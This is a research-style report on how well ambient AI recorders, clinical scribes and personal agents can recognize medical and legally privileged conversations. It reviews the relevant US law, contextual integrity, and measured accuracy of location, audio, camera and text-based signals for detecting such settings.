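# Recognizing Privileged and Confidential Settings in Ambient AI Assistants

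## What privileged and confidential settings are, and what an assistant must do in them

An ambient assistant is software that listens to or watches its surroundings without anyone addressing it each time, and uses what it takes in to write notes, give answers or take actions. Most of what it hears is ordinary conversation, but an assistant that runs all day will eventually hear conversation that the law or a professional duty protects.

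A warehouse worker in New York who has hurt her back on the job might wear a recorder on her wrist all day. At ten she sees her doctor, describes the pain, admits that she takes more of a painkiller than the label allows, and mentions that her sister once had trouble with the same drug. At two she asks a lawyer whether she can bring a claim against her employer, and the lawyer tells her which part of her story is weak. In the evening the recorder's app shows her a summary of the day and offers to draft an email to her manager about when she will return to work.

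Although the worker is invented, the equipment she uses is already on sale. This report examines how reliably such a device can recognize that the ten o'clock and two o'clock conversations differ from the rest of her day, and whether it then behaves differently.

### The kinds of ambient assistant

Amazon announced two wearable recorders in October 2026, both of which are always listening. The Bee Frontier goes on the wrist or clips to a shirt, and the Bee Eclipse attaches magnetically to a phone (Romero, 2026, *Amazon launches two Bee AI recorders to remember everything you say*). Siddiqui (2026, *Forget basic transcriptions*) reports that Plaud, a rival maker, has two million users. In June 2026, Plaud was planning a wearable that would feed data directly to AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks. Smart glasses also have a camera, so they can capture a chart on a screen as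 well as a voice.

In medicine, the usual ambient assistant is the clinical scribe, which records a visit and drafts the note for the clinician to check. Scribes have spread fast. *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences* (Gerke and Simon, 2025) cites the American health system Kaiser Permanente, which announced a rollout to 40 hospitals and over 600 medical offices. England's National Health Service approved 19 suppliers in 2026, according to Rice University's *Who’s writing your medical record?* The Mayo Clinic also records patients' exchanges with nurses, including in emergency rooms, unless the patient opts out. 404 Media's *Mayo Clinic is Using AI to Listen to Emergency Room Visits* reports that some patients probably do not know about the recording.

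Offices use AI notetakers that join or record meetings. According to *AI Meeting Assistants* (Thomas and Pregasen, 2026), written for the law firm Holland & Knight, these tools may produce audio, transcripts, summaries, action lists and a searchable archive that ties remarks to individual speakers.

Personal agents are a less obvious kind of ambient assistant, because many of them never listen to a room. Meta launched one, Muse, in the United States in September 2026. It connects to a user's email, calendar or health information (Albergotti, *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, 2026), and it can send email, fill out forms and negotiate for the user (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). An inbox holds letters from doctors and lawyers, so an agent with access to it faces the same problem in writing. Recorders are also gaining the abilities of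 agents. T3's *Amazon is turning Bee's wearable into a proactive 'second brain'* describes an upgrade that lets the Bee device draft emails and create calendar invitations.

Confidentiality depends most on when an assistant starts to listen and what it can do afterwards. Zhu and Callison-Burch (2025), in *Overhearing LLM Agents*, classify systems by both. Some monitor everything while they are on. Some wait for the user to press a button, though even these may need a rolling buffer of recent audio to make sense of the request, so a device that looks idle may still be holding the last few minutes. Others process a recording after the event. A last group starts on a rule, such as when the user enters a conference room or a calendar meeting is about to begin. The same rule could also switch a recorder off. They also separate read-only tasks, such as looking something up, from tasks that change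 the user's environment. Sending the worker's email to her manager is in the second group.

### Confidentiality, privilege and consent to recording

People often run these together, and an assistant built on one of them will get the others wrong.

Confidentiality is the duty of a person who receives information to keep it within a relationship. In American health care, the main federal source of this duty is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which restricts how clinicians, hospitals and insurers use and disclose identifiable health information. HIPAA also binds the "business associates" that handle this information for them. States add their own laws. Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026) gives the California Confidentiality of Medical Information Act as an example.

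The duty depends on who holds the information, not on what was said. If the worker's doctor uses a clinical scribe, Gerke and Simon's analysis suggests that the scribe's vendor is a business associate and that HIPAA covers its copy of the visit. HIPAA most likely does not cover the wristband company's copy of the same conversation, because that company works for her rather than for the clinic.

Many confidential settings are not medical. Thomas and Pregasen name merger talks, trade secrets, personnel matters and calls about security incidents. A court can usually order people to hand over records of such meetings if the records are relevant to a lawsuit.

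Privilege protects against such an order. Where the legal conditions hold, a client can refuse to reveal confidential communications with a lawyer made for the purpose of legal advice. The classic way to lose this protection is to let an outsider hear or read the communications. Thomas and Pregasen point out that notetaker vendors route audio and text through external servers and may keep the data. Whether that amounts to disclosure to a third party depends on the contract and on whether the vendor counts as the client's or lawyer's agent. Courts have begun to rule on how using AI tools affects privilege.

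Consent to recording is a separate issue, which in the United States falls mainly under wiretapping and eavesdropping law. A one-party rule requires consent from only one participant, who can be the person recording, while an all-party rule requires it from everyone. New York is generally a one-party state and has no law specific to ambient tools, according to *Summary of Research Related to Use of Ambient Intelligence Tools* (2026) by CHCANYS, an association of the state's community health centers. California is an all-party state, and CTRC's *Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026) tells clinicians there to get explicit consent from everyone in the room before recording each encounter. Spoken consent is enough. The law firm McDermott stresses in *All about AI scribes* that accompanying relatives must consent too.

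Sources differ on how many states require every party's consent to a recording. *When visits become ‘on the record’* (2018), from the internists' magazine I.M. Matters, put 39 states and Washington, D.C. under the one-party rule, which leaves 11 all-party states. *Ambient AI lawsuit highlights importance of patient consent*, from Becker's Hospital Review, also gives 11 as of 2026, while McDermott writes of "more than a dozen". Part of the gap probably comes from how sources classify states that have one rule for phone calls and another for in-person conversations. On any of these counts, roughly three quarters of the states let one participant record without telling the others. *Behind clinic doors* (Regan, Pyle and colleagues, 2026) warns that clinicians may not know which rule applies to them, and some institutions have no official guidelines on recording.

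Both of the worker's recordings are lawful under New York's one-party rule because she took part in both conversations and agreed to record them. She breaches no confidence at the clinic either, since she is free to share facts about her own back. But at two o'clock her device sent her lawyer's assessment of the case to a consumer electronics company, so her employer's lawyers can now argue that she disclosed it to an outsider. The argument may fail, but she would rather not have to contest it.

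If the doctor had worn the wristband instead, the eavesdropping law would still be satisfied, because the doctor is also a party to the conversation. But if the device passed the patient's words to a company that had no agreement with the clinic, the doctor would very likely have violated HIPAA and a physician's ordinary duty of confidentiality.

An AI scribe could also comply with HIPAA and still break California's recording law. HIPAA permits many uses of health information for treatment, payment and operations, but *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* notes that it is "not a blanket patient consent rule for every AI scribe". Patients have already sued over recorded visits. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026), which mainly covers European law, treats consent to recording as separate from consent to care and from the legal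 basis for any later use of the data.

A signed consent form may not cover every use of a recording. In *US v Hollern*, which Gerke and Simon discuss, patients had signed forms that authorized a chiropractor to record them for medical purposes. The chiropractor used the recordings to coach other chiropractors in selling long courses of treatment, and was convicted under the Federal Wiretap Act.

### Contextual integrity

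The *Hollern* patients had no objection to being recorded for their care; the problem was where the recordings went and why. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, and a flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of the context it came from. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to voice devices in the homes of older adults.

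The theory describes any flow of information by five parameters: who sends it, who receives it, who it is about, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared (the transmission principle). Here are two flows of the same fact from the worker's day.

| Parameter | She tells her doctor | The assistant puts it in the email to her manager |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The worker | The assistant, in her name |
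| Recipient | The doctor | The manager |
| Subject | The worker | The worker |
| Type of information | Painkiller use | Painkiller use |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | To arrange her return to work |

The subject and the type of information are the same in both columns. A filter that looks only for medical words would therefore block both flows or neither, although the first is the reason for going to a doctor and the second could make her lose the job. An assistant has to track where it learned the fact and on what terms to tell the two flows apart.

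When she talks about her sister, she is the sender of the information and her sister is its subject. The sister was not in the room and did not consent. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* raises this problem for clinical scribes, which capture details about relatives and friends whom patients mention.

Information can also reach a new recipient without anyone sending it. Cuadra and colleagues note that Amazon's Alexa by default saves interactions to the associated account, where anyone with the password can access them. If the user is an older person, the person with the password may be a grandchild or whoever set up the speaker.

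Contextual integrity lists the facts engineers need to establish about a flow, but it does not supply the norm for judging that flow. Cuadra and colleagues stress that norms are social products that can shift as technology creates new contexts. The people involved can also change the terms. If the worker asks her assistant to send the clinic summary to her husband, that flow is fine because she chose it.

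### Four steps and two kinds of error

An assistant that handled the worker's day well would have to do four things. First, it would sense the setting, using sound, place, calendar or other signals to work out that she is in a consultation or a legal meeting. Second, it would decide to act on that, since a system can detect a cue and still change nothing. Third, it would limit the recording by pausing it, narrowing it or deleting what it had already captured. Fourth, it would limit later disclosure by keeping whatever it still holds out of the wrong summary or email. The steps can fail separately. Even flawless sensing doesn't help if the pause function does not work, and the first two steps are unnecessary if the user switches the device off at the clinic door.

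The right action also differs by product. A wearable that detects a medical consultation might reasonably stop recording. A clinical scribe that did so would be useless, since its purpose is to record the consultation. It needs to detect exceptions during the visit, such as a patient who has declined recording or a relative who walks in halfway through. Gerke and Simon's hypothetical patient, "XY", wants to ask about cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms without being recorded. XY refuses the scribe, gives in when the doctor explains how much the practice relies on it, and then never asks the question. Better detection would not have helped XY, because the setting was already obvious to everyone.

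Sensing can go wrong in two directions. A miss is a confidential setting that the assistant fails to recognize. A false alarm is an ordinary setting that it treats as confidential. Making a detector more sensitive generally cuts misses and adds false alarms, so a designer has to weigh one against the other. If p is the probability that the present setting is confidential, and stopping is the right response when it is, then stopping has the lower expected cost whenever

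p > F / (F + M)

where F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the assistant should stop at anything above a 5% chance.

When a false alarm stops the device from recording, the audio it would have captured is lost, and people will stop using a recorder that keeps cutting out. But the people in the room can still write down what they remember or ask each other again.

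If an assistant fails to recognize a privileged or confidential conversation, it can turn that conversation into a recording, a transcript, a summary and an action list. Thomas and Pregasen warn that the other side in a lawsuit may be able to demand each of these. Scribe transcripts carry a similar risk because they hold asides that a physician would have left out of the note, and they could be requested in a malpractice case or complaint review. Amazon lets Bee customers delete transcripts and summaries at any time, which helps if the customer notices the recording. But deleting a summary does not recall one that has already been emailed, and a business notetaker's contract may let the vendor keep data it has derived from the meeting. Once litigation is under way, a legal hold can forbid deletion. The worker, who went to the lawyer because she was thinking of suing, could have to preserve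 the recording she most wants to erase. If a court decides that sending the audio to the vendor waived the privilege, deleting the file will not restore it.

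## Which signals reveal the setting

Deleting a recording may come too late to protect anyone, so an assistant needs to recognize a confidential setting early, ideally before anyone speaks. It can use six kinds of signal: location, the calendar, background sound, the voices present, the camera's view and what people say. Researchers have measured most of these, but usually for other purposes, such as marketing, hearing aids or health surveys, and rarely in real consultations.

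A patient taking a telehealth call in her kitchen, a doctor at a dinner party, and two friends having lunch in a hospital cafeteria could each mislead an assistant that relied on the wrong signal. Only the telehealth call is clearly confidential, and from the outside it looks the least like a medical visit.

### Location and Wi-Fi

A phone estimates its position from satellites, nearby Wi-Fi networks and cell towers, and software matches that position to a map of named places. The simplest rule is to pick the nearest venue. Geofencing software instead draws a boundary around each clinic on a list and counts a visit when the phone stays inside for some minimum time.

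Position errors are large compared with the distance between neighboring offices. *POIFormer* (Saxena, Alkhadra and colleagues, 2025) gives typical errors of about 20 meters for a smartphone's GPS indoors or in a city, 10 to 20 meters for Wi-Fi positioning and 2 to 5 meters for Bluetooth. A dense city center can have more than 50 venues within 100 meters. The injured worker's lawyer may well share a building with a dentist and a sandwich shop, so location alone may not show which one the worker is visiting.

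The POIFormer paper tested several methods of matching a person's stays to venues, using simulated movements around Los Angeles with position errors added. Guessing the nearest venue was right 26% of the time, while the paper's own model, POIFormer, was right 72% of the time. POIFormer scores each candidate venue on how well the time and place of the stay fit that category of venue, and on how well the category fits the rest of the person's movements. On real phone data from 81 people around Lausanne, where venues are sparser, POIFormer was right 92% of the time and the nearest-venue guess 90%.

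A live assistant would probably not match these figures, because POIFormer uses the time the person left and the places they visited afterwards. An assistant deciding whether to record when the person arrives doesn't have that information yet.

An older study of clinic visits shows that a location rule can work in a test and fail badly in daily life. Marsh, Hirve and colleagues (2020), in *Validating a GPS-based approach to detect health facility visits*, gave phones to 200 mothers in rural Pune district, India. To tune their geofences, they first had field workers stage ten-minute visits to 15 health facilities and tried 432 combinations of settings. With the best combination, 78% of the detected visits were real. The same settings then detected 22,251 visits in the mothers' own data, and the mothers confirmed 440 of them, or 2%. The field workers had spent the day going to clinics, but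 many of the mothers lived near them, and false alarms were more common where facilities were close to a participant's home or clustered together. The length of the detected visit did not help separate real visits from false ones.

Geofences also miss visits. In the 2021 paper *GPS Mobile Health Intervention Among People Experiencing Homelessness*, alerts matched only 3 of 16 recorded hospital or emergency visits. Four of the visits happened in a month when the app was faulty, and three while the participant's phone was lost or stolen.

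Google has tried location-based protection at scale, promising in 2022 to delete visits to abortion clinics from users' Location History soon after they happened. Accountable Tech's *As Google Rolls Out New Privacy Commitments* describes eight test trips to Planned Parenthood clinics in seven states, which the advocacy group arranged in 2023. After four of them, Google had removed the clinic's name from the map but kept the route to it. According to Accountable Tech's *Google promised to delete location data on abortion clinic visits* (2024), this improved on a 60% retention rate in an earlier round, and a Google Maps director disputed the findings. If the group is right, Google's software recognized the clinic in those four cases, since it removed the name, but wrongly kept the route.

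A Wi-Fi network's name can be better evidence than coordinates, because a clinic's network often carries the clinic's name. But a hospital's guest network usually reaches the cafeteria too. Neither signal helps with a telehealth call taken at home on the home network.

### The calendar

A calendar entry is the only signal that can be available hours before the conversation. Software can read its title, location, invitees and start time, and a language model can interpret "Dr. Sharma, 10:30" without special training. The calendar also works well for telehealth calls, if the patient has entered them.

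Many people write only "appt" in their calendar, and emergencies aren't on it at all. Appointments also run late. If the doctor is 25 minutes behind, an assistant that relies on the calendar will pause recording in the waiting room and may resume halfway through the examination.

*Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (Srivastava, Basu and colleagues, April 2026) comes closest to measuring which signals reveal the setting. It describes CONCORD, a design for an always-listening assistant that combines the user's words with GPS, the Wi-Fi network name and calendar events to work out what vague phrases such as "here" or "tomorrow" refer to. In synthetic dialogues, CONCORD detected 78% of the phrases that needed resolving. Its answers had an average similarity of 58% to the correct ones, partly because places have several names, such as "Clinic Hallway" and "North Wing Corridor" in the paper's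 example. Only the word "clinic" matters for confidentiality, so neither figure measures how often CONCORD would recognize a medical appointment. The calendar entries were also synthetic, and probably clearer than most people's.

### Background sound

A sound-scene classifier converts a short audio clip into a chart of loudness at each pitch over time, then uses a neural network to pick one label from a fixed list. Researchers compare these classifiers in a regular competition called DCASE. *Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification with Device Information in the DCASE 2025 Challenge* (Schmid, Primus and colleagues, 2025) reports on a version that suits wearables, because each model had to fit in 128 kilobytes of memory. The models sorted one-second clips from European cities into ten scenes, such as metro station and urban park, none of which was a clinic or an office. The winner was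 right 61.5% of the time and the organizers' baseline 53.2%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

The microphone greatly affects accuracy. Before it was tuned to particular devices, the baseline scored 63% on the main recorder and 43% on one simulated device that was missing from its training data. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026) calls this problem acute in homes, because every home sounds different. Accuracy can also fall when a system has no label for the kind of recording it is processing. In *Domain-Agnostic Incremental Learning for Sound Classification* (2026), a baseline averaged 52.5% across two collections of recordings when it had to infer the source of each clip, and 63.8% when the researchers supplied it.

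*Enhancing Situational Awareness in Wearable Audio Devices* (2025) reports a higher figure, 91.7%, for a classifier meant for wearables, but the researchers trained and tested it on synthesized recordings.

The most relevant test in a real hospital is *Characterizing Dynamically Varying Acoustic Scenes from Egocentric Audio Recordings in Workplace Setting* (Jati, Nadarajan and colleagues, 2019), which used data from 86 nurses and other clinical staff who wore audio badges during their shifts. Bluetooth receivers around the building supplied the true locations. From five seconds of sound features, the best model correctly identified whether the wearer was in a nurse station, patient room, medication room or lounge 59.4% of the time, compared with about 46% for always answering "nurse station". The model often confused medication rooms with patient rooms, probably because both are fairly quiet.

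That confusion suggests that consultations may also be hard to recognize by sound, since they too take place in quiet rooms. Some hospital sounds are distinctive. In *Machine listening in a neonatal intensive care unit*, Tailleur, Lostanlen and colleagues (2024) detected alarms, oxygenators and footsteps with a sensor that never stored audio, and the detections agreed with records from electronic badges. But an office where a doctor asks about back pain has no such equipment, and a lawyer's meeting room sounds like any other meeting room.

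Talking makes the task harder still. *A Switching Mechanism for Selecting Environment-Adaptive Personalized Gains in Hearing Aids* (2026) cites earlier work in which more foreground speech lowered scene accuracy. Jati and colleagues' results are less clear. Their best model dropped to 55.6% on clips where the wearer was talking, but it had only about a third as many of those clips to train on, and a smaller model did not drop.

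General audio language models can describe a scene without a fixed list of labels, but in 2024 their answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. *Roadmap towards Superhuman Speech Understanding using Large Language Models* (2024) tested several models with nine versions of the same question, and Qwen2-Audio's accuracy ranged from 5% to 36%. Today's models are likely to be much better, but anyone testing them should still vary the prompt.

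### Who is speaking

Speaker verification turns a few seconds of speech into a list of numbers that characterizes the voice, then accepts the speaker as a match if the list is similar enough to one from a stored sample. CONCORD uses this to keep only its owner's speech. Srivastava and colleagues set a strict similarity threshold because they reasoned that recording a stranger is worse than losing some of the owner's words.

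CONCORD reports inconsistent accuracy figures. On conversations from 232 YouTube videos, it reports a false positive rate of 0.8%, a true positive rate of 99.2% and a false negative rate of about 12%. The true positive and false negative rates must add up to 100%, so the true positive rate should be about 88%. The 99.2% figure is most likely a mislabeled true negative rate, since it equals 100% minus the false positive rate. If so, the system rarely records strangers but misses about 12% of what its owner says.

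Recording only the owner protects bystanders but still captures confidential speech. The worker's wristband would no longer record her lawyer's view of the case, but it would still record what she told the lawyer and her admission about the painkillers.

Software can also separate the wearer's speech from everyone else's without a stored voice sample, because the wearer is closest to the microphone. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022) did this with smartwatch recordings from 18 homes in *Automated detection of foreground speech with wearable sensing in everyday home environments*. They reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 80%. Television accounted for 22% of their one-second clips, slightly more than the wearer's own speech, so dialogue from medical dramas is likely to cause some false alarms.

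Knowing that the other person is a doctor or a lawyer would help an assistant detect a consultation. A stored voice sample could identify a family doctor who agreed to provide one, but not a new specialist. At the dinner party, it would cause a false alarm all evening, because a doctor's voice is the same off duty. If another guest took the doctor aside to ask about a lump, the conversation would become more private even though the same people were in the room.

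A clinical scribe could get more from simply counting voices, since a new one may belong to a relative who has just walked in.

### What the camera sees

Earlier wearable cameras tried to recognize sensitive places directly. PlaceAvoider learned what places looked like after its user marked them as sensitive, so it could recognize a clinic only if the user had already marked it. PrivacEye combined the camera's view with the wearer's eye movements and closed a physical shutter when the situation seemed private.

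*EgoVeil* (Wang and Zhang, November 2026) studied what people wanted hidden in their own recordings. Ten participants wore Ray-Ban Meta glasses in daily life and recorded about 6.1 hours of video. They then reviewed their own footage, marked whatever they considered private and explained why.

Participants disagreed with one another about what to hide, and their judgments depended on context, so no fixed list of sensitive objects would have produced their choices. Some hid the shipping labels on their packages, while others did not mind them. Participants did not object to a blank computer screen but marked one that showed email or a private conversation. Two wanted to hide the label on a pill bottle but not the bottle. One asked to mask their own legs because they were shaking, which the participant considered a bad habit.

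EgoVeil uses one model to describe what the camera records and another to judge what is private. Software divides each frame into regions, and a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, describes each region. The second model compares the description with up to three similar past decisions by the wearer, then scores masking the region and keeping it. If the scores are close, EgoVeil asks the wearer.

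Wang and Zhang tested EgoVeil by treating each participant as a new user and processing the clips in order. EgoVeil masked 84% of the regions that people wanted hidden. When a general vision-language model had to pick out the private regions directly, it found only 8%. EgoVeil's balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, was 92%, which means it left more than 99% of harmless regions alone. Its precision, the share of masked regions that people wanted hidden, was only 58%, because a frame contains so many harmless regions that even a small error rate leads to many being masked.

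On the last fifth of each person's clips, recall was 25% with no stored decisions from earlier clips and 92% with all of them. Relying on past decisions suits things people see every day, like screens and mail, but someone who visits a lawyer once in ten years gives the system almost nothing to learn from.

EgoVeil also has a narrower task than an ambient assistant, since it decides only whether to blur part of a picture, while the assistant must recognize whether the wearer is in a consultation. Masking a medical chart doesn't stop the microphone from picking up the conversation. The current version is too slow for live use, so Wang and Zhang ran every test on stored video.

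There is demand for something broader. In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 525 actual or potential wearers and bystanders of camera glasses in China. In sensitive settings, 65 to 90% of bystanders would take some defensive action. The researchers propose that glasses protect people automatically in these settings, which assumes the glasses can recognize where they are. In a clinic, an examination table or an eye chart might be enough to identify the setting. During the telehealth call, the camera would capture a laptop on a kitchen table, and only the image on the screen would show who else was on the call.

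### The words themselves

Words are the most specific signal. A language model can judge what kind of conversation is taking place from a transcript produced by speech recognition. "How long have you had the headaches?" suggests a consultation whether someone asks it in a kitchen or a clinic. Classifiers can also look specifically for legally privileged text, though the purpose of the conversation matters as much as its vocabulary in identifying privilege.

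CONCORD infers how close two people are from their words. Srivastava and colleagues tested it on about 5,700 dialogues covering nine relationships: doctor and patient, lawyer and client, colleagues, client and developer, manager and employee, teacher and student, teaching assistant and student, friends, and housemates. A language model wrote the dialogues from planned events and planned gaps in what each assistant could hear. Three students independently labeled a sample of 500, with good agreement.

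Because each assistant hears only its owner, it is missing half the conversation. CONCORD looks for important gaps, such as the time of an appointment, and asks the other person's assistant to fill them. Before replying, that assistant puts the relationship into one of three trust levels:

- *Intimate*, with signs such as "mom", "babe" or "grab that".
- *Social*, with first names and moderate formality.
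- *Professional*, with formal language, requests like "could you", and titles such as "Dr.", "Mr." or "Ms."

A disclosure gate then combines the trust level with the sensitivity of the information. It never gives bank credentials or government ID numbers to anyone outside the intimate level. In other cases, it may reveal the information, reveal part of it, ask the owner privately, or stay silent. If the owner has been deliberately vague ("I had some personal stuff"), the gate treats the subject as more sensitive.

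Srivastava and colleagues compared CONCORD with an unaided language model and with the same kind of model prompted to review its own reasoning.

| Task | Unaided model | Self-reviewing model | CONCORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing gaps (true positives) | 46.2% | 45.8% | 91.4% |
| Noticing gaps (false positives) | 22.8% | 19.5% | 6.8% |
| Assigning the trust level (accuracy) | 95% | 97.0% | 96.4% |
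| Withholding what it should (true negatives) | 66.5% | 94% | 97.0% |
| Sharing what it should (true positives) | 56.3% | 12% | 86.0% |

CONCORD's 96% score for trust levels does not measure how well it recognizes medical and legal conversations. Doctors, lawyers, managers and colleagues can all fall into the professional level, so a system could score perfectly without distinguishing a consultation from a budget meeting. CONCORD's design also contributed little to the score, since the unaided model already reached 95% and the self-reviewing model did slightly better than CONCORD.

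CONCORD made a difference at the gate. The unaided model assigned the right trust level in 95% of cases but failed to withhold information in about a third of the cases where it should have. Recognizing a relationship was evidently much easier than acting on it. The self-reviewing model avoided most leaks by sharing almost nothing.

The three levels also work poorly in medicine. CONCORD's policy reveals even highly sensitive information to intimates but withholds anything of medium or high sensitivity from professional contacts. Unless the worker set her own permissions, her assistant could tell her husband's assistant about the painkillers and withhold the same fact from her doctor's. Contextual integrity would suggest the reverse, because she shared the fact for treatment and her doctor is the one who needs it.

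CONCORD does not use the trust level to stop recording, either. The level only affects what one assistant tells another.

Real conversations are also messier than these. In the doctor-patient dialogue that the paper prints, the patient opens with "Hi, Dr. Sharma, I'm here for my appointment." Few patients identify the setting so clearly. Near the end, the same two people talk for several turns about her bicycle, and a system that looked only at those lines would mistake the appointment for a casual chat. CONCORD partly addresses this by locking the conversation into the professional level once it has seen enough signs of distance.

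Medical words also produce false alarms. That evening, the worker may repeat much of what the doctor said when she tells her sister about the appointment. The friends in the hospital cafeteria may be discussing somebody's surgery.

### The timing problem

An assistant can judge a setting from words only after it has captured part of the conversation. The doctor-patient dialogues in CONCORD's test set have a median of 51 turns and last about 15 minutes, or roughly 18 seconds a turn. CONCORD uses the current turn and the five before it to find gaps. An assistant that waited for that much text before judging the setting would have captured nearly two minutes of conversation. By that point in the printed dialogue, the patient has described her headache and dizziness. A greeting that names the doctor could reveal the setting in the first turn, but a lawyer's client who starts by talking about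 traffic may take much longer to say anything that reveals it.

Location is often a slower signal than expected, because a geofence needs a minimum stay to avoid counting everyone who walks past. *Digital Tool-Assisted Hospitalization Detection* (2023) describes a geofence that reacted only after a phone had spent at least four hours near a hospital or other health facility. That delay is sensible for counting hospital admissions, but a 15-minute consultation would end long before the geofence reacted.

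One way to avoid the delay is to pause on weak early evidence and then use what people say to confirm it. The worse a miss is compared with a false alarm, the weaker that evidence can be. If a miss is 19 times as bad, pausing is justified when the chance that the setting is confidential is above 5%. A calendar entry with a doctor's name at the right hour easily exceeds that threshold. The geofence alerts in Marsh and colleagues' study would not have reached it in daily life, where only 2% were real, although the same geofences looked excellent in the staged test.

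But the words people say can confirm that a pause was right only if the device keeps listening. It could process speech on the device and hold it in a temporary buffer until the setting is clear, though some confidential speech would then be stored for a while. If it switches the microphone off completely, it loses the words, its most specific signal, and cannot hear that the pause was a mistake or that the consultation has ended. It then has to rely on the worker's location, her calendar or the worker herself to decide when to start again.

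## Recognizing legal privilege from what is said

An assistant could understand every word of a meeting and still misjudge whether it was privileged, because American privilege law depends partly on facts that nobody in the meeting says.

### The legal tests

In *United States v. Heppner*, a ruling about a defendant's exchanges with a chatbot, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) set out the usual federal test for attorney-client privilege. The communication must be between a client and the client's lawyer, and its purpose must be to obtain or provide legal advice. The client and lawyer must also intend it to be confidential and actually keep it confidential. Courts read the test narrowly because privilege keeps relevant evidence out of a case.

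Work-product protection is separate from attorney-client privilege. It covers material people prepare because they expect a lawsuit, such as a lawyer's notes from a witness interview, and it doesn't require a communication between lawyer and client. It is also harder to lose, because work product usually stays protected unless it goes to an adversary or is likely to reach one, while voluntarily disclosing a privileged communication to any outsider generally waives attorney-client privilege.

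Neither protection covers the underlying facts. The injured worker's employer can ask her under oath how she hurt her back, but not what she told her lawyer about it.

A recording is poor evidence on most of these points. Lawyers seldom announce that they are acting as lawyers, and in-house counsel often also hold management roles. Someone who joins a call on mute can't be heard in the audio. If an assistant notices an outsider, it also has to know why they are there, since an accountant who is helping the lawyer give advice may not break confidentiality. A recording also can't show whether someone will disclose the conversation later. *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms* (Gronvall, Keeling and colleagues, 2019) cites a legal treatise that lists at least 24 actions and situations that can end a privilege.

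Even judges who have the whole text may need outside evidence of its purpose. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti had to decide whether a company could withhold two internal investigation reports, one by its compliance counsel and one by a compliance investigator. He read both privately, along with declarations supporting the privilege claims. He concluded that the company had made the reports in anticipation of litigation rather than in the ordinary course of business, and let it withhold them.

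### One sentence on three calls

Suppose Dana runs operations at a furniture company, and Priya is its in-house lawyer and also sits on its management committee. Dana calls Priya three days in a row and each time says, "If we close the Albany warehouse before March, we don't owe the bonuses."

| Day | What Dana wants | Who is on the call | Privileged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Priya's reading of the bonus agreements | Dana and Priya | Very likely |
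| Tuesday | Priya's opinion on whether the savings justify losing the staff | Dana and Priya | Probably not |
| Wednesday | Priya's reading of the bonus agreements | Dana, Priya and a property broker | Probably not |

The surrounding conversation may help an assistant tell Monday's conversation from Tuesday's, particularly if Dana adds "can we do that under the contract?" But people often ask for legal and business advice together. Many courts then look for the primary purpose of the conversation, which two lawyers could disagree about even with the full transcript.

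The Monday and Wednesday calls might sound identical if the broker never speaks. A notetaker on a video call could check the participant list, but a wristband on Dana's desk could not. If Priya had brought the broker in to explain a lease so that she could give legal advice, Wednesday's call might still be privileged.

On Thursday, Dana forwards the broker the assistant's summary of Monday's call. She has probably waived the privilege, so a label that was correct on Monday is now wrong.

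### How well software classifies privileged text

Lawyers have used software to look for privileged documents for years, because a company in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents and hold back the privileged ones. Gronvall and colleagues had an unusually large set to test on, with 8.7 million documents that lawyers had already reviewed in a real legal matter. About 537,000 of them, or 6%, were privileged.

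The legal team's list of more than 5,500 search terms caught 94.7% of the privileged documents, but only 20.4% of the documents it flagged were privileged. Some of the false alarms came from terms such as "priv\*", which also matches "private". Of the documents containing "counsel\*", 52% were privileged, although lawyers regard the term as hopelessly broad.

Gronvall and colleagues also trained a statistical model on about 14,600 documents. When they set it so that half of the documents it flagged were privileged, it found 57% of the privileged ones. When they set it to find about as many privileged documents as the keyword list did, 10% of the documents it flagged were privileged, so it was worse than the list overall. But it found 11,090 privileged documents that contained none of the keywords.

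Much of a list like this consists of lawyers' names, email addresses and law firms' web domains, so it relies on who took part as well as what they discussed. In another matter that Gronvall and colleagues describe, the list left out one law firm's name and missed more than 100 privileged documents. An assistant in a meeting room gets much less of this information, because people rarely say email addresses aloud and those who know each other may never use a surname.

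Language models understand text far better than the 2019 model, which only counted words. *To Redact, or not to Redact* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) tests them on a different privilege, deliberative-process privilege, which lets government agencies withhold internal opinions and recommendations about decisions they have not yet made. Neither Dana's company nor the injured worker could claim it, because it belongs to the government. The test is still informative because the software has to judge whether a sentence gives an opinion or recommendation, as well as what it is about.

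The test set contained 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House documents and emails, 29% of which were labeled "always deliberative". Larooij and Graus mainly wanted to know how well a small model running on an agency's own computers could do, since agencies often can't send unreviewed documents to an outside company. They used Qwen3.5 9B, which runs on a consumer graphics card, and compared it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and with BERT, an older language model that other researchers had trained on labeled sentences from the same collection.

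| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, question only | 46% | 71% | 0.56 |
| Qwen, five random examples | 60% | 58% | 0.59 |
| Qwen, reasoning in steps | 75% | 54% | 0.63 |
| Qwen, reasoning and five examples of earlier errors | 80% | 54% | 0.65 |
| Qwen, vote among several agents | 40% | 77% | 0.53 |
| Gemini, question only | 81% | 55% | 0.66 |
| BERT, trained on labeled sentences | 71% | 73% | 0.72 |

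The reasoning prompt had Qwen check whether the sentence came before a final decision, then whether it expressed an opinion or recommendation, before answering. The error examples were sentences from other batches that Qwen had got wrong when prompted with just the question.

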